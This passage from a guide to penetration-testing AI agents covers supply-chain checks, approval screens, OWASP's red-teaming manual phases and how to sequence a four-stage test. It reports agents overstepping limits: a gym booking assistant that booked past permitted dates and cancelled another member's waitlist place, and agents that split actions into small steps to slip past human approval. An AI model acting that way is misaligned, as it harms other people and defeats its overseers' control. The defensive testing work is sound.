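Stage two checks third-party tool servers, including whether the agent's software notices when the tool definitions change. The shop also depends on a model, an agent framework and many software libraries. An attacker who compromises one of these may never need to contact the assistant.

A penetration test is poorly suited to this problem, because a supplier can publish a harmful update a month after the test. But the tester can check how the shop accepts updates by placing a harmlessly altered copy of a library in the test environment. The installation should fail because the file doesn't match the approved version. The tester can also pick a library and ask the owner which systems use it and in what version. If the owner takes two days to find out, any emergency repair will be delayed by two days as well.

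For companies with many agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose measuring patch half-life, the time until half of the vulnerable deployments are safe. If a company has 40 affected agents and repairs 20 in six days, the half-life is six days. The company should also report how long the last repair took, because the half-life doesn't cover the remaining repairs, and a forgotten agent could stay vulnerable for a year.

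### Misplaced trust and agents that go too far

OWASP describes operators who approved harmful actions because an agent gave them a confident, polished explanation. Stage two checks that the approval screen shows the real amount, order and card, but a staff member who sees the correct details may still approve a bad refund because the assistant's reasons sound convincing.

The tester can measure this by asking some staff to judge a set of refunds with the assistant's explanation and others to judge the same refunds without it. The set should include some refunds that the shop ought to refuse. If staff approve more of the bad ones when they can read the explanation, the shop could show it only after they have checked the order themselves. This partly tests the staff, so the rules of engagement have to allow it.

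An agent may also divide a large action into small ones that nobody questions. ZwillGen's revised article lists this among the ways agents get past human approval. An approver who sees each step separately can decide reasonably every time and still permit something they would have refused as a whole. The approval screen should therefore show what the agent has already done for the same customer or task.

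Cases where an agent goes too far without an attacker are the hardest to place in the four stages. ZwillGen retells a news story about an Australian gym member who asked an assistant to book a class. Without any injected instructions, the assistant found a way to book beyond the permitted dates, then cancelled another member's place on a waiting list to move its user up by one. Stage two testing would have found that the gym's system let one member cancel another's place. Testing whether an agent would try this requires an open-ended task with a legitimate goal and a blocked route to it.

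### OWASP's guide and manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* of January 2025 divides testing by layer of the system. Its fourth layer, behaviour at run time, is the natural place to test chained attacks. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, this layer covers business processes and how several AI components interact in production. An owner who uses the four stages could add this layer as a fifth part of the test, after testing the separate parts in their own stages.

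OWASP's newer manual, *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), follows the engagement from beginning to end. In July 2026 NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it, described Version 1.0 as a draft open for public comment. OWASP's page for the manual doesn't call it a draft, and the file name of the cover image contains "Oct26", so the comment period has probably ended. The table follows NeuralTrust's account of the manual's eight phases.

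| Phase | What the testers do | Equivalent in a four-stage test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning and scoping | Agree on goals, skills and rules of engagement | Setup |
| 2. Reconnaissance and fingerprinting | Learn about the design, for example by inferring the model from its refusals | Setup, and the start of each stage |
| 3. Surface mapping | Chart the ways in, data flows and guardrails | The inventory |
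| 4. Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Most of the four stages |
| 5. Persistence and escalation | See whether a compromise lasts and whether it reaches restricted actions | Parts of stages two and three |
| 6. Post-exploitation and impact | Establish what the attack exposed and how far the damage extends | Proof and severity of each finding |
| 7. Evaluation and reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them | Counting the results |
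| 8. Post-engagement and remediation | Turn successful attacks into alerts and repeat tests | Retesting |

The four stages fit mainly inside the manual's fourth phase. That phase's prompt injections and jailbreaks belong to stage one, its poisoned documents to stage three, and its harmful generated code to stage two if the agent runs it. But the manual's fifth phase covers corrupted memory, which belongs to stage three, and forbidden actions, which belong to stage two. A team that uses both schemes has to decide where to record these findings so that it doesn't count them twice.

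NeuralTrust's summary of the exploitation phase doesn't mention the APIs around an agent or its running costs, so a team working from that summary should add stage four. The phase also includes poisoning a model's training data and copying a model using its answers, two attacks that the four stages leave out. The shop can leave both to the company that provides its model.

In the eighth phase, the testers also give the owner a way to detect each successful attack, such as a monitoring rule. If the shop can't repair the voucher tool until next month, it can at least alert a member of staff whenever the assistant issues a voucher above £100.

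### A fixed order or a return to earlier stages

Working through the stages in order makes the test easier to plan and to compare with last year's. It also keeps the later stages from being neglected, since a team that finds an interesting jailbreak on the second day could otherwise easily spend a week on variations and never examine the payment API.

But a late finding can make earlier results out of date. In the ZwillGen case, the assistant became more willing to plan attacks after the testers removed its safety rules. Any refusals recorded before that change would have been weak evidence of how it behaved afterwards. If the tester discovers in stage four that a customer can rewrite the refund assistant's prompt, the tester has to repeat stage one with the prompt under the attacker's control.

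None of these sources compares the two approaches on the same system, so the choice is a matter of judgement. A sensible compromise is to complete all four stages once, then return to earlier stages when a finding gives the attacker something new, such as another place to put text, a credential, a permission, or control over the agent's instructions. A reworded version of an old injection gives the attacker nothing new, so it doesn't justify a return. The list of what each finding needs and provides shows where to go back.

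On the first pass, a tester with only a chat window has to start with prompts, but one with the source code may do better to start with the tools, because knowing the worst each tool can do helps them choose goals for the prompt attacks. If the team finds a problem that puts real customers at risk, it should interrupt the planned sequence to tell the owner that day.

The team could keep returning to earlier stages indefinitely, so it should reserve time for this in advance. In a 20-day test, it might spend 12 days on the first pass, five on returns and three on the report. The team starts its returns with the combinations that could do the most harm and stops when they yield nothing new or the five days are over. The report lists the combinations the team didn't try, so the next tester can begin with them.
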